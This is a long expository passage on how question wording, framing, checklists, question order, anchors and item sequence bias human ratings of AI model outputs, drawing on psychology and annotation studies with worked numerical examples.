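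The leak makes order matter too. If each total shrinks to 90% before the next pair arrives, the variable stream's lead under "Which is higher?" falls from 8 points to 1.8, because the stream ends on a 30. The lead would be 11.9 if the order were 30, 70, 30, 70.

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, argue that this rule, despite its obvious flaws, helps when the mental totals are noisy, because partly discarding the momentarily lower value makes the final choice more accurate. But it can also make preferences circular. Suppose three models answer the same three prompts, and the answers deserve 6, 4 and 2 for model X, 4, 2 and 6 for model Y, and 2, 6 and 4 for model Z. All three average 4. A rater who compares answers prompt by prompt and counts the weaker one at 80% prefers X to Y by 11.6 to 10.8. She prefers Y to Z and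 Z to X by the same margin. A ranking built from such comparisons would then depend on which pairs of models the evaluator tested.

### Batch A wins and loses

If a rater asked "Which batch is better?" triples the weight of batch A's best output, A scores 5.58 against batch B's 5.0, and the rater picks A as better. If the same rater, asked "Which batch is worse?", triples the weight of A's failure instead, A scores 4.58, and the rater picks A as worse. An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would get a clear ranking without knowing that the other question would reverse it.

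A much milder bias is enough if raters compare outputs in pairs, as in the number experiments. Put each output in A beside one in B. Since every output in B is a 5, it doesn't matter which goes with which. A has the better output in six pairs, a tie in three and the worse output in one. Let ties count in full, ignore the leak, and let the output that doesn't fit the goal lose a fraction *d* of its value:

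- Under "better", A totals 53 − *d* and B totals 50 − 30*d*, so A is always ahead.
- Under "worse", A totals 53 − 37*d* and B totals 50 − 5*d*, so A falls behind once *d* exceeds 3/32, or about 9%.

That threshold would be 11% on a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, so the exact figure means little. A does less well under "worse" mostly because the rater gives less weight to its six good outputs, which can happen even if she doesn't react unusually strongly to the failure.

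Other research suggests that A might win consistently. Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025), in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, found that people who compare outcomes tend to choose the option that gives the better outcome most of the time. That option typically has many results somewhat above its mean and a few far below, much like batch A. If a rater counted wins, A would win six comparisons and lose one, and its failure would count only as that one loss, however bad it was. She would therefore call A better and, if she used the same rule for the opposite question, call B worse.

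The two accounts therefore conflict on the kind of batch that worries evaluators. Olschewski and colleagues were defending their explanation against critics, and their evidence concerns payoffs that people learn from experience. That evidence doesn't establish which rule raters would follow when judging ten essays.

### Comparing batches or rating them one at a time

A "better or worse" question also makes the rater consider two batches at once, which may change the weights whichever word the question uses. In *Constructing Preference From Sequential Samples*, Vanunu, Pachur and Usher (2018) had 30 students rate the same sequences of slot machine payoffs in two formats, one sequence at a time and in groups. In the grouped format, students preferred more variable machines when the average payoff was high and steadier ones when it was low. In the one-by-one format, the effect of variability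 did not depend on the average in this way.

Most students' one-by-one ratings were best described by a rule that treats the average and the spread as separate ingredients:

rating = a × mean + b × standard deviation + c

Here *b* is negative for someone who dislikes variation and positive for someone who likes it. For grouped ratings, a running tally fitted most students better. Each payoff *x* raises the tally if it is above a reference value R and lowers it if below, in either case by |x − R| raised to a power γ. When γ is greater than 1, extreme payoffs count disproportionately. Payoffs also count less as they get older. Vanunu and colleagues reason that remembering a mean and a spread for each of several sequences is hard, while a tally needs only one number per sequence.

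Whether A or B rates higher can depend on the reference value. With γ = 1.5 and no fading, A's tally is 17.1 and B's is 10 for a rater who regards 4 as normal, but A's is −0.2 and B's is 0 for one who regards 5 as normal. With γ = 1, which gives extremes no extra weight, A leads by 3 in both cases. A rater with low expectations sees batch A as a run of successes, while one who expects every output to earn a 5 gives more weight to the failure.

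Grouping also affects how people treat batches of different sizes. Vanunu and colleagues describe an experiment by Brusovansky, Vanunu and Usher in which participants saw sequences of ratings for lecturers. One lecturer had six high ratings, and another had the same six plus three lower ones that were still above average. Participants tended to prefer the lecturer with six ratings when they evaluated the lecturers one at a time, as if averaging, but the one with nine in the grouped format, as if adding. A model that contributes more decent outputs to a side-by-side comparison could therefore gain an advantage even if the extra outputs lower its average.

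Rating one batch at a time has a bias of its own. *Over- and underweighting of extreme values* (2024) describes a study in which 586 people either averaged a single stream of numbers or compared two interleaved streams. Those who averaged a single stream gave extreme values too little weight. In related experiments, people told to compare two streams gave extreme values too much weight. If raters treat outputs the same way, a glaring failure could hurt a batch more when it is compared with another batch than when it is rated alone. However, Müller's participants rated one sequence at a time and still scored it below the average of its images, so studies of number streams may not predict how people judge errors they can see and understand.

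The task affects how people weigh numbers even when there is only one set. Vanunu, Hotaling and Newell reported in 2020 that extreme numbers in an array counted more when people chose between a sure outcome and a random draw from the array than when they estimated its average, and that the difference was greater under short time limits. A similar study of model outputs could ask one group whether they would rather have an output of known quality or a random one from the batch, and ask another group how good the batch is on average. For a user who doesn't mind risk, both answers should depend on the mean. The finding suggests that people making the choice would give more weight to the best and worst outputs, particularly if they are hurried.

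### Attention follows the goal

Eye movements can show whether people look for different things when asked different questions. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) first asked 31 hungry people to bid for individual snacks, to measure how much they valued each one. The participants then saw pairs of snacks and picked the one they would like to eat in some blocks and the one they would prefer to avoid in others.

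Sepulveda and colleagues separated an option's value from whether people were trying to find it. Participants looked longer at the more valuable snack when choosing what to eat and longer at the less valuable one when choosing what to avoid. Under both questions, the longer they looked at a snack, the more likely they were to select it. Earlier research had also found that people look longer at the option they end up choosing, and many researchers inferred that looking at something makes it seem more valuable. In those studies, however, the valuable option was also the one people were trying to find.

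A second experiment replaced snacks with circles full of dots. Its 32 participants looked longer at the circle with more dots when they had to find the one with the most, and longer at the circle with fewer when they had to find the one with the fewest. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the last two places each participant had looked, so the glances people often give an option just before selecting it probably don't explain the results by themselves.

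A person's goal takes a moment to affect where they look. Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014), in *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, tracked the eyes of 23 people who chose which of two foods to keep or which to discard. Under both instructions, participants tended to look first at the food they preferred, about 0.4 seconds after the pair appeared. When discarding, they began to favour the food they would reject about 0.2 seconds later. A good image might therefore draw a rater's attention at first even when she is looking for the worse batch, but if she spends a minute on ten answers, she has plenty of time to redirect her attention to suit the question.

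In *Selective Integration*, Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues connect such findings to choices between accepting and rejecting. They propose that people gather information through a narrow window of attention that favours whatever fits their goal. However, each option in the eye-tracking experiments was a single snack, food or circle. The experiments show that people look longer at the option they are about to select, but not that people comparing batches of ten outputs look longer at the best outputs in a batch when asked "Which is better?" and at the worst ones when asked "Which is worse?"

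A 2021 experiment by Vanunu, Hotaling, Le Pelley and Newell is closer to a comparison of batches, because each gamble contained an array of possible payoffs. They varied the font size of the payoffs and the framing of the task, and found that the highest payoffs and those in the largest font had the most influence on choices. An evaluator who fixes the layout therefore controls only one of two influences on how much weight raters give each output.

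### Choosing and rejecting written descriptions

A reversal between choosing and rejecting was well known before the experiments with number streams. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir published eight problems in which one group of students chose an option and another group rejected one. Seven of the problems paired an "enriched" option, which had more good and more bad features, with an "impoverished" option, which was closer to neutral. Batch A, with its 7 and its 1, resembles an enriched option, and batch B an impoverished one.

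In the best-known problem, students decided which parent should get sole custody of a child. Of those asked which parent to award custody to, 64% picked the enriched parent, and 55% of those asked which parent to deny custody picked the same one. These percentages add up to 119%. They would add up to about 100% if the question made no difference, because denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other. Shafir explained this by compatibility, arguing that people give more weight to good features when choosing, because they are looking for reasons to accept an option, and more weight to bad features when rejecting, because they are looking for reasons to refuse it.

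Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 online workers, using Shafir's descriptions and questions. The table shows the sum of the percentage who chose the enriched option and the percentage who rejected it. The compatibility hypothesis predicts totals above 100%.

| Problem | Shafir (1993) | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
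|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 119% | 102% |
| Holiday destination | 115% | 96% |
| Course to take now or postpone | 110% | 95% |
| Lottery, first pair | 125% | 113% |
| Lottery, second pair | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream flavour | 117% | 103% |
| Candidate in an election | 113% | 80% |

Only the two lottery problems in the table clearly supported the original finding. The election problem showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the remaining four showed no clear effect. The eighth problem, a choice among three lotteries, also went in the opposite direction, so whether the options were lotteries or people does not fully explain the results. Across all eight problems, the standardised effect was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in the original study.

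Many Labs 2 (2018), a larger project, had already failed to reproduce the custody result. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, lists it as finding a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of his eight problems, had not varied the order of the options, and had used descriptions whose meaning could have changed since 1993. Chandrashekar and colleagues addressed the first two objections but deliberately kept the old descriptions.

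Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, returned to that last objection. They found that several of the original features had changed from good to bad or the reverse, and wrote updated versions that reproduced the 1993 findings. If a feature meant as a strength now looks like a weakness, the enriched option no longer has the intended mix of strengths and weaknesses, and the test can fail even if compatibility is real. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, stood by their count of two successes in eight. The reversal seems possible with suitable materials, but an evaluator cannot assume that hers will produce it.

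The replication also supported a different explanation, Douglas Wedell's 1997 accentuation hypothesis. It holds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between options count for more when they choose. An enriched option should therefore do better under "choose" than under "reject" if it is attractive overall, and worse if it is unattractive. The replication's election problem fits this prediction, since only 9% chose the enriched candidate but 29% kept him when the task was to reject someone. Shafir's own students showed the opposite pattern, which accentuation cannot explain, with 21% choosing that candidate and only 8% keeping him.

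A study can distinguish compatibility from accentuation by asking both which batch is better and which is worse. Under compatibility, a majority of raters asked for the better batch could pick A, and a majority asked for the worse batch could also pick A. Under accentuation, raters who prefer A would favor it by a larger margin when asked for the better batch than when asked for the worse one, but they would rank it above B in both cases.

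### Using both questions in a study

The participants in these experiments judged numbers, snacks, dots and short descriptions, not generated text, so an evaluator who applies the results to model outputs is extrapolating. She can check whether the problem exists in her own study by asking both questions, which takes little extra work.

A researcher should first specify what raters are comparing. To compare averages, she can ask, "Which batch has the higher average quality across all ten outputs?" To compare the worst outputs, she can ask, "Which batch contains the most harmful answer?" Even a precise question may not remove the bias from a comparison of averages, since Kunar and colleagues asked for the higher average and still found an effect of colour.

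When comparing means, she can then give half the raters the opposite wording, "Which batch has the lower average quality?" The groups must be separate because a rater who answers both questions will probably try to be consistent. The share who pick A as better and the share who pick A as worse should add up to about 100%, as in the table above. If they are 60% and 55%, the total is 15 points too high, which is about three standard errors with 200 raters in each group but only one and a half with 50.

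Two simple explanations need to be ruled out first. If A is always on the left, raters who click the left option without reading will raise A's share under both questions, so the software should randomize which side each batch appears on. Raters may also misread "lower" as "higher". If 80% think A is better and one in ten of those asked for the lower batch misreads the question, 26% will pick A as the lower one instead of 20%, and A's two shares will add up to 106% instead of 100%. A few practice pairs with obvious answers would show how common this misreading is.

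If the excess remains, spread may be affecting the comparison. The evaluator should look at the item ratings, or collect some if she has none, and report the share of failures alongside the comparison. Averaging the two groups' answers does not reliably correct the problem, because the pull towards the best output may not equal the pull towards the worst. With tripled weights, for example, the midpoint of A's two scores is 5.08, below its true mean of 5.3.

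A total of 100% does not show that raters weighted the outputs equally. If every rater judged each batch by its worst output, they would all pick B as better and A as worse. Their answers would be consistent, but they would be wrong if the task was to compare the batches' means.

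## Wording the instructions, criteria and answer options

Before giving a score, a rater usually reads a task description, criteria, one or more questions and a set of answer options. Any of these can shift the score even when the outputs stay the same. Evaluators have often left this text out of their papers. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) sampled 81 text generation papers from four conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 51 used human raters, and only 8 of the 51 gave the wording of the questions. Readers of the other 43 could not check whether the wording favoured one model. Reporting may have improved since then.

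### Questions that assume the answer

Schoch and colleagues argue that asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" primes raters to see A as more fluent. They suggest asking how the two sentences compare in fluency instead. Their opinion paper uses hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show how far such wording would shift a rating.

The answer options can create a bias even if the wording doesn't change anyone's mind. Suppose five raters judge A's fluency relative to B's as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which averages 0. If the options run from "no more fluent" (0) to "much more fluent" (3), the two raters who prefer B have to answer 0, and the average rises to 0.6. The evaluator would report a small advantage for A, although the raters saw none on average.

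The task description can also favour one model. In another of Schoch and colleagues' examples, a researcher's model ends every sentence with a full stop, and the instructions tell raters that such sentences are more formal than those ending with an exclamation mark. In a third, the researcher has read her own model's outputs for so long that the "good examples" she picks for the instructions resemble them. In both cases, she may not intend to cheat. Schoch and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Dell and colleagues in which people who knew which system the interviewer had developed were more likely to say they preferred it, even when it was inferior.

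An evaluator can avoid much of this by hiding which system is hers and asking someone who hasn't seen either model's outputs to choose the examples.

### "90% acceptable" or "10% unacceptable"

Attribute framing occurs when people evaluate something differently because one of its properties is described in positive rather than negative terms. The task stays the same, unlike when people are asked to reject options instead of choosing them. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth described the same ground beef to some people as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. People judged the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference was smaller among those who had tasted it.

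A line above a batch saying that 90% of the model's outputs are acceptable, or that 10% are unacceptable, works like the label on the beef. If the tasting result carries over, the choice of wording should matter less to a rater who reads ten short captions than to one who skims ten long reports or can't judge the content herself. The simplest solution is to leave the line out. If a reviewer needs the figure to decide on a release, "9 acceptable, 1 unacceptable" gives her both descriptions.

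Opposite words in a question may not work as exact opposites. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite a classic example from survey research, in which people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Similarly, a reviewer might be unwilling either to approve a batch or to block it. The paper also cites evidence that wording affects opinions more than reports of fact. That is a reason to ask how many of the ten answers contain a false statement instead of asking whether the batch is acceptable.

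### Criteria and checklists

Giving raters a list of criteria may change how much each fault counts in their overall rating. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer, and then gave an overall score.

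For almost every kind of error, the second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, but part of it could arise simply because the second group also marked the errors. A worker who mistakenly saw a contradiction could both mark it and lower her score, while the first group's scores had no such link to the marks. The second group also earned twice as much per pair of texts and may have read them more carefully. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

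The checklist also changed which model came first:

| Source of the texts | Score without the checklist | Score after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

MPT's lead over Falcon with the checklist fits the errors that workers found. They marked 8.1% of Falcon's texts as misrepresenting the request and 6.9% as containing irrelevant material, compared with 3.1% and 2.2% of MPT's. But the gaps in score were small, with Falcon ahead by 0.03 points without the checklist and MPT ahead by 0.11 with it. In a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues, with 1,500 texts, the five models ranked in the same order with and without the checklist, apart from one tie. All five scored slightly higher after the checklist, so checking for errors doesn't always make raters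 harsher. The models are now outdated, but people's reactions to a checklist are less likely to have changed.

Whether a checklist improves the overall rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure. When raters had no checklist, refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Those priorities are wrong for medical summaries, and a checklist could help correct them.

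However, it can only do so if raters find the errors. Workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In the second experiment, they marked factual errors in 4.3% of the texts that models wrote without style instructions. The researchers checked a subset themselves and found errors in 20.3%. When the models were instructed to sound authoritative, workers marked errors in 2.2% of the texts, and the researchers found them in 24.6% of the subset they checked. The researchers' marks aren't a perfect standard, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many workers did not check the facts thoroughly.

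Raters may also let one fault affect several criteria. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. This mismatch makes a text irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts, despite instructions to judge each criterion separately. An evaluator who adds up the marks would count one fault several times. Writing the checklist before anyone has seen the outputs at least prevents her from building it around one model's known weaknesses.

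### Asking about the worst output first

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed the inclusion/exclusion account of how thinking about one member of a group affects later judgements. They argued that people form a temporary impression of whatever they are judging. Assimilation occurs if people include the member in that impression, and contrast can occur if they exclude it and use it as a standard of comparison.

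Schwarz and Bless tested this with political scandals. People who had just thought about a disgraced politician trusted politicians in general less, but they trusted specific other politicians more. The disgraced politician is a member of the group, so thinking about him lowers people's impression of politicians as a whole. When people judge another individual, they compare that person with him, which makes the other politician look more honest.

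The same could happen if a page asks "Which of these ten outputs is the worst?" before it asks for an overall rating. The worst output belongs to the batch, so the overall rating would probably fall, as batch A's did when its failure had triple weight. Yet raters might give the other nine outputs higher individual scores, because they look good next to the failure. If the next question began "Leaving that output aside", raters should judge only the remaining nine.

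Raters may also exclude the worst output from their overall rating without being told to. In a 1991 study, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and then with their life as a whole. The two answers were more closely related in this order than in the reverse order. The relation weakened when an introduction presented the questions as a pair, apparently because people then took "life as a whole" to mean the rest of their life. A page that groups "worst output" and "overall quality" under one heading could have the same effect on some raters. Since rating the worst output first could either pull the overall rating toward it or lead raters to leave it out, it is safer to ask for the overall rating first.

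### Explaining a rating before or after giving it

Many evaluators ask raters to explain their score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, tested whether it matters if the explanation comes first. In one experiment, 219 people recalled a restaurant meal that had left them either satisfied or dissatisfied. Some rated the meal from 1 to 5 and then wrote a review of at least 30 words, while the others wrote the review first. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

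| Experiment and meal | Rating first | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| First, satisfying | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| First, dissatisfying | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| Second, satisfying | 4.76 | 4.31 |
| Second, dissatisfying | 1.69 | 2.01 |

People gave more extreme scores when they rated before writing a review. Wang and colleagues attribute this to quick emotional reactions, which the effort of writing moderates. Their figures need checking, because they report a standard deviation of 0.92 for the mean of 4.86, and the maximum possible with that mean on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 0.74. The experiments also had no independent measure of meal quality, so they can't show which order gives more accurate ratings.

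Wang and colleagues also compared about 7 million ratings on Yelp, where users rate businesses before writing a review, with about 800,000 on Letterboxd, where users review films before rating them. Yelp's ratings were more extreme. But the two sites have different users who rate different things, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of order.

If the experimental result holds for model outputs, asking raters for an explanation before the score would narrow the gap between good and bad batches. In the first experiment, the gap between satisfying and dissatisfying meals shrank from 3.0 points to 2.0. The same batch could still win a comparison, but a good batch could fall below a fixed pass mark. An evaluator who compares this month's ratings with last month's should therefore ask for the explanation at the same point in both months, either before or after the score.

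### One screen or several

Kern and colleagues use the term annotation sensitivity for the influence that data collection methods have on human labels and on models trained with them. In late 2022, they had 917 online workers label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but they used one of five layouts:

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
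|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Workers applied each label least often when both labels appeared on the same screen. This may be because a worker who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other, whereas separate screens require an answer for each. When workers went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, those who assigned a label in the first round used it more often than those who assigned it in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second round less accurate.

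An evaluator cannot apply a standard correction for these differences, because they are not consistent across experiments. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, Beck and colleagues found that workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. But the workers used the offensive language label most often when both labels were on one screen, which is the opposite of the later result.

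The layout also affected classifiers trained on the labels. On a test set that combined labels from all five layouts, classifiers trained on the one-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy at detecting offensive language, 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.) This doesn't prove that the one-screen labels were wrong, because four-fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts.

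Checklists for model outputs often list several possible faults beside each output. If an evaluator's checklist fit on one screen for the first model but was split across two for the second, she could record a fault rate seven percentage points higher for the second model even if the outputs were equally good. The checklist therefore needs the same layout for every model in a comparison.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

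A sarcastic reply might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters who see both readings have to choose one answer, compared with when they can select every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose two panels of 100 raters each judge whether a reply is toxic. On the first panel, 50 raters think only "toxic" is reasonable and 50 think only "not toxic" is. On the second, 20 raters accept only "toxic", 20 accept only "not toxic" and 60 accept both. If raters must choose one answer and those 60 split evenly, both panels will be divided 50 to 50. If raters can select every reasonable answer, 50 will select "toxic" on the first panel and 80 on the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic needs to know how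 many raters find that label reasonable, which can't be worked out from the forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues studied how forced-choice ratings, which allow only one answer, affect the choice of a judge model, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. Developers often pick the judge that agrees most with human ratings. If people tend to answer "not toxic" when in doubt and a judge tends to answer "toxic", the two will often disagree even if the same replies are ambiguous to both. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings that allowed several answers.

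An earlier version of the paper compared eight judges. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when Guerdan and colleagues measured agreement with forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when they allowed for several reasonable answers. Both models have since been superseded.

This reversal depends partly on how many of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the toxicity data contained only forced choices. In an analysis with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still the best choice if the share was 20% or less, but Mistral Small was better than it at 30% or more. To find out the real share, an evaluator has to offer raters the extra answers.

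A researcher can let raters show that more than one answer is reasonable by using a "select all that apply" list, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, within their model of how people rate, forced choices reveal which answers raters consider reasonable only if every combination of answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, "maybe" is probably the better format, since workers in Kern and colleagues' study applied fewer labels when they could tick several boxes on one screen.

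### A flawed questionnaire, rewritten

Suppose an evaluator wants to know the average quality of ten news summaries and how many contain factual errors. Her first draft has seven lines.

| First draft | Rewritten line | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Our new model wrote these ten summaries. Good summaries are short and direct." | "Here are ten news articles, each with a summary. Read all of them before you answer." | The draft reveals whose model it is and may define quality by that model's style. |
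| "Only 10% of this model's summaries are unacceptable." | (Deleted) | The line frames the batch and gives raters a number to anchor on. |
| "Which summary is the worst?" | The same question, at the end of the page | Raters who have just picked out the worst summary may give it extra weight or leave it out. |
| "How much better are these summaries than usual?" (slightly, moderately, much) | "What is the average quality of the ten summaries, counting each one equally?" (1 = very poor, 7 = excellent) | The draft has no answer for a poor batch, and raters may differ on what is usual. |
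| "Explain the rating you are about to give." | "Explain your rating in one or two sentences." (after the rating) | The evaluator's earlier studies asked for the explanation last, and a new order could change the scores. |
| "Tick any problems you noticed: inaccurate, dull, repetitive." | For each summary: "Does it contradict the article?" (yes, no, maybe: both answers are reasonable) | Raters have to answer for every summary, and the evaluator can count the errors. |
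| "Is this batch acceptable?" (yes, no) | "How many of the ten summaries would you publish without changes?" (0 to 10) | A "no" could mean one bad summary or ten. |

The rewritten page asks for the average quality first, then the explanation, the factual checks, the number of publishable summaries and the worst summary. In this order, the overall rating reflects what raters notice without prompting, and the factual checks give a separate count of errors. An evaluator who wants accuracy to count for more in the overall rating can put the factual checks first, but must then do so for every model she compares.

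## How earlier outputs and displayed scores shift later ratings

Item ratings can show whether one output counted too much in an overall rating, but only if the item ratings are sound. When a rater scores ten outputs in a row, the score she gives an output can depend on any number she saw on the page before starting, the output she read before it, and what she has learned about how good the outputs in the batch tend to be.

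### A number on the screen

Some evaluators show raters a reference output with a score beside it and ask them to score other outputs relative to it. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested how this affects ratings of chatbot replies. In the study, 77 online workers each rated 50 sets of replies from three models for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Of these workers, 41 also saw a standard reply to each conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. The other 36 saw no standard reply or score.

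The workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings. When both questions were on one screen, their average was 72.9, compared with 58.9 for the other workers. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. The workers who saw the reference also generally agreed more with each other. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they hardly agree.

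| Layout and quality | Agreement without the reference | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Both questions on one screen, coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| One question per screen, readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| One question per screen, coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Santhanam and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to anchoring, but they cannot tell whether the number or the standard reply was the anchor. Workers may also have used the number to decide which scale to use. When people can enter any number, one may give an excellent reply 50 and another may give it 500. A reference score of 100 gives them a common unit. A scale from 1 to 7 already has a common unit, so a displayed score could have a smaller effect there.

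The effect also came almost entirely from workers who took longer than average. With both questions on one screen, the slower workers averaged 39.7 without the reference and 72.4 with it, while the faster ones averaged 71.2 and 73.5. The other layout showed a similar pattern. The four groups of slower workers had only 4 to 11 people each, so this is weak evidence that slow raters are more prone to anchoring. But it counts against the idea that only careless raters are affected.

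Workers can agree more without becoming better at judging replies. If the standard reply were a joke, for example, and workers started scoring replies by how closely they resembled it, they would all give a serious, helpful reply a low score. To find out whether ratings have become more accurate, an evaluator needs to compare them with something that doesn't come from the same raters, such as errors she planted herself.

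### The output just before

Search companies pay people to label how relevant web pages are to a query, and the same person often labels several pages for one query in a row. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, tested whether a label depends on the page before it. They took 400 queries from Bing and chose a target page for each. One group of assessors labelled only the target, as Bad, Good or Perfect. Two other groups labelled a different page for the same query before labelling the target. Three assessors from each group judged every page, and the majority decided its label.

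Assessors tended to repeat the label they had just given if it was Good or Perfect. But after a Bad page, they were less likely to call the target Bad than assessors who had seen only the target. Ratings thus shifted towards those of relevant pages (assimilation) and away from those of irrelevant ones (contrast). Shokouhi and colleagues plotted the share of each label without giving percentages, so the direction of the shifts is clearer than their size.

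Some of the apparent assimilation could come from lenient assessors, because the same people labelled both pages and three lenient assessors would tend to label both Good in either order. Strictness can't explain the result for Bad pages, because strict assessors would have labelled both pages Bad.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, estimated the size of such effects in existing collections of labels. They modelled each answer as follows:

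current answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × correct answer + noise

If workers judge every item on its own, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ indicates assimilation and a negative one indicates contrast. For questions with two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues used the equivalent logistic regression.

Workers showed contrast in both tasks of that kind. In one, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, and β₁ was −0.169 among workers who were right at least 60% of the time. At that value, a worker who would say "yes" to an item 50% of the time after a "no" would say "yes" to it about 46% of the time after a "yes". In the other task, workers decided which of two events happened first, and β₁ was −0.567, which would lower the same 50% to 36%. The workers may have expected a mixture of answers and felt that a repeat was unlikely, an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

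Ratings of translations on a 100-point scale showed slight assimilation instead. β₁ was 0.03 for reliable workers, so a previous score that was 10 points higher raised the current score by about 0.3 points. If the same coefficient applied to batch A, the output after the failure would score about 0.13 points lower on the 7-point scale (0.03 × 4.3) than it would after an average output. β₁ was 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

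Mathur and colleagues found that translations received higher scores when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations using one worker's scores and 0.12 using the average of 15 workers' scores. Averaging did not remove the bias because all the workers who rated a set saw the translations in the same order and so shared it.

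### When to expect assimilation or contrast

The direction of the shift seems to depend on the answer format. Mathur and colleagues found contrast when workers chose between two answers and assimilation when they rated on a long scale. But headline ratings on scales of 100 or 200 points showed no significant effect once they excluded unreliable workers. In the headline task, workers rated seven qualities for each headline, so six other ratings separated consecutive scores for the same quality.

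The number of earlier items may matter more. Shokouhi and colleagues describe a study by Scholer and colleagues in which assessors who began with many highly relevant documents gave lower labels to later ones. They suggest that a run of similar pages changes what an assessor expects in general, while a single page hardly does. On this account, a rater might score an essay generously after reading one excellent essay, but after five she would expect excellence and score a middling essay harshly. This explanation does not fit the contrast after a single Bad page.

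One annotator described a possible contrast effect after a run of similar texts. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people rate the subjectivity of texts from 0 to 100. The annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have begun looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. Nobody tested this impression.

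Ratings can also drift during a session without depending on any particular earlier item. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the tweet labels from Kern and colleagues' experiment with five layouts. Workers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but they could not separate these effects from contrast or assimilation because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order.

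### When the order carries information

Earlier items can also help a rater understand the current one. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues recorded 28 people answering personal questions and cut the recordings into 2,574 short clips. Online workers rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded in each clip. Some workers heard clips from all the speakers in random order, while others heard each answer's clips in their original order. The speakers had rated their own emotions after each answer, which gave the researchers a standard independent of the workers' ratings.

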